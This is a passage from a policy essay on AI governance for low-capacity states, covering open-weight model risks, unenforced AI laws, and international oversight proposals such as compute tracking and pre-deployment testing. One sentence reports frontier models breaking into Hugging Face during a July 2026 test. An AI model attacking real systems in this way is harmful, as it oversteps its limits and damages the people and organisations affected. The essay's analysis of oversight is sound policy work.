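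This evidence concerns the evasion of trade controls, so it applies to safety rules only by analogy. It does suggest that a country without a frontier developer can affect frontier training by having its customs office record what leaves its ports. Those records may do more to keep training where regulators can see it than a statute on dangerous capabilities would.

### Models that anyone can download

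An *open-weight model* has published weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can't recall those copies, see how people use them or stop someone from training the safeguards out. A duty to test and reduce dangers therefore has to work before release, because afterwards the developer can't fix the copies, whatever any country's law requires.

Application-level rules are easier to enforce than model-level rules when weights are open, because a regulator can still revoke the licence of a bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Open weights also benefit small states, which can adapt a model to local languages and keep using it if the developer leaves the market.

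The strongest open-weight models come from China and trail the best closed models by some months, which gives defenders time. Suppose that in January a closed model can first find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and its developer privately warns the software's makers. In September, an open model that anyone can use gains the same ability. A hospital in Paris that installs updates every month has the fix by then, but one in Turkana that updates every two years probably doesn't.

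Frontier models can already attack real systems, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Once an open-weight model has the same skills, anyone can use it to attack a target of their choice. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that recent cyberattacks and outages had exposed weak points in the digital systems the world depends on, and that AI was amplifying the threats (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

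The poorest countries may be unable to count such attacks. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to a World Bank figure in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). An autumn with no recorded attacks in the poorest countries would therefore be weak evidence that none happened there.

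### Who bears the harm from an incautious release?

Some AI policy specialists accept that dangerous models will eventually spread, and want societies to prepare by securing software, watching for disease outbreaks and teaching people to recognise fakes. If a rich country does this well, its officials and developers may decide that a more capable model is safe to release. But the model will also reach countries that have made none of these preparations.

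Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release leads to attacks that would do $100 million of damage in each of two countries without any defences. The first country's defences prevent 95 percent of the damage, so it loses $5 million. The second country's defences prevent 40 percent, so it loses $60 million, twelve times as much. A developer that looks only at the first country will underestimate the damage from the release.

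Countries differ in expertise and contacts as well as money. A country with few electrical engineers takes longer to restore power after an attack on its grid. A new government that faces many faked videos may have no contact at the company whose model produced them.

One reasonable objection is that a country with fewer digital systems gives hackers less to attack. Another is that some defences spread almost for free, because a software company that fixes a flaw sends the same update to Nairobi and Paris. Poor countries may also lose the most from delay if a model could help where doctors and teachers are scarce. allAfrica reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but also needed to spread faster in the Global South.

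The first two objections are weakest for the countries in between, which have moved their payments and tax records online but can't secure them. A free update helps such a country only if somebody installs it. To act on the argument for caution, developers could assess a release against the defences of the countries where it will do the most harm, and warn response teams abroad before the release. They wouldn't have to withhold every model from everyone.

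At the same summit, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted the right to cut off access to a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". A government could include that right in its own contracts, and it would help if a model a ministry had bought began to misbehave. But it wouldn't stop a hacker in another country from attacking Barbados with a downloaded model.

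### What an unenforced law does

A law that nobody enforces can reduce safety. A hospital that believes the government has checked every registered AI system may drop the test it used to run. Nominal coverage then rises while the chance of the required conduct falls. Foreign partners can make the same mistake if they read the statute without asking about enforcement cases. The law also takes up staff time, as the Basel banking rules did in small central banks.

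Selective enforcement may be the most serious danger. If a law covers 500 companies, nearly all of them break it, and the regulator brings ten cases a year, officials can find a violation wherever they look. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the ten companies were the most dangerous or the least friendly to the government. In a related field, Bangladesh's authorities used the Digital Security Act of 2018 against journalists and government critics, and the country replaced the law in 2023 after years of protest. An AI law with broad offences and prison terms for directors, like Kenya's bill, would be open to similar abuse. A law that only requires suppliers to file documents would be much harder for a vindictive minister to abuse.

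Unenforced laws can still have some benefits, because courts can apply a statute even when the regulator is idle. A patient whose hospital ignored a legal duty to assess its chatbot has a stronger claim than one who has to persuade a judge that the duty should exist. Such lawsuits require people who can afford to sue and judges the government can't instruct, so unenforced laws help least in states whose courts are as weak as their regulators.

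A dormant law can also become a working one, as Kenya's data protection law did within a few years. This is less likely after a decade without enforcement, because companies have learned to ignore the law.

The claim that a law earns a country a voice in international negotiations is harder to support. Kenya and South Africa both signed a call for control of frontier models in September 2026, though neither had binding rules for developers of such models. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and according to allAfrica, Guterres said it was the first discussion of AI for 111 of the countries there. Countries can evidently join international talks without a statute. Cai and Guan argue that a seat at the talks matters less than the ability to evaluate models, regulate procurement and obtain computing power, and a weakly enforced law provides none of these.

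### Proposals for international monitoring

If a handful of companies in two countries do most frontier training, an agreement binding those companies would achieve far more than fifty separate statutes. Outsiders can do some of the monitoring. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. These methods can reveal a giant data centre but not what its owner is training there, so checking a developer's safety work would still require access to the company.

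On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the most specific proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations. UN members would also explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

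The first list of supporters of the call for global AI oversight included the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission, among them the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Moldova. Four days later, 26 countries supported it, but not the United States or China (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026). By 20 November, 32 did. The call creates no legal duties, and its supporters host only a small share of frontier training.

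At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that can't carry out the measures. A few days earlier, he had argued that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 24 November, he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build the systems, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

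His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the proposal more modestly before the summit. According to Global Issues, he said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. If so, it would mostly add capacity at the point of use, where the worked example suggests small states can gain the most. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres wants a global fund for AI capacity-building. Either could support the joint language tests that no small regulator can afford alone.

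Leading developers as well as governments have signed France's Paris Call for AI security. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles in return for market access. If countries with large markets required this, small states would benefit from a threat of exclusion that they can't make themselves. This would work only if the principles were exact enough for officials to check whether a company had followed them.

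Chatham House doubts that binding coordination is possible under current conditions. It argues that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights. The UN also usually decides by consensus, which weakens texts towards what the most reluctant member will accept. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis.

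If the American and Chinese governments ever reached an agreement, it could cover more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute without any low-capacity state signing it. Those states would then depend on its terms, including whether anyone outside the two countries could see the results.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the one-year deadline. Governments are due to gather for a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.
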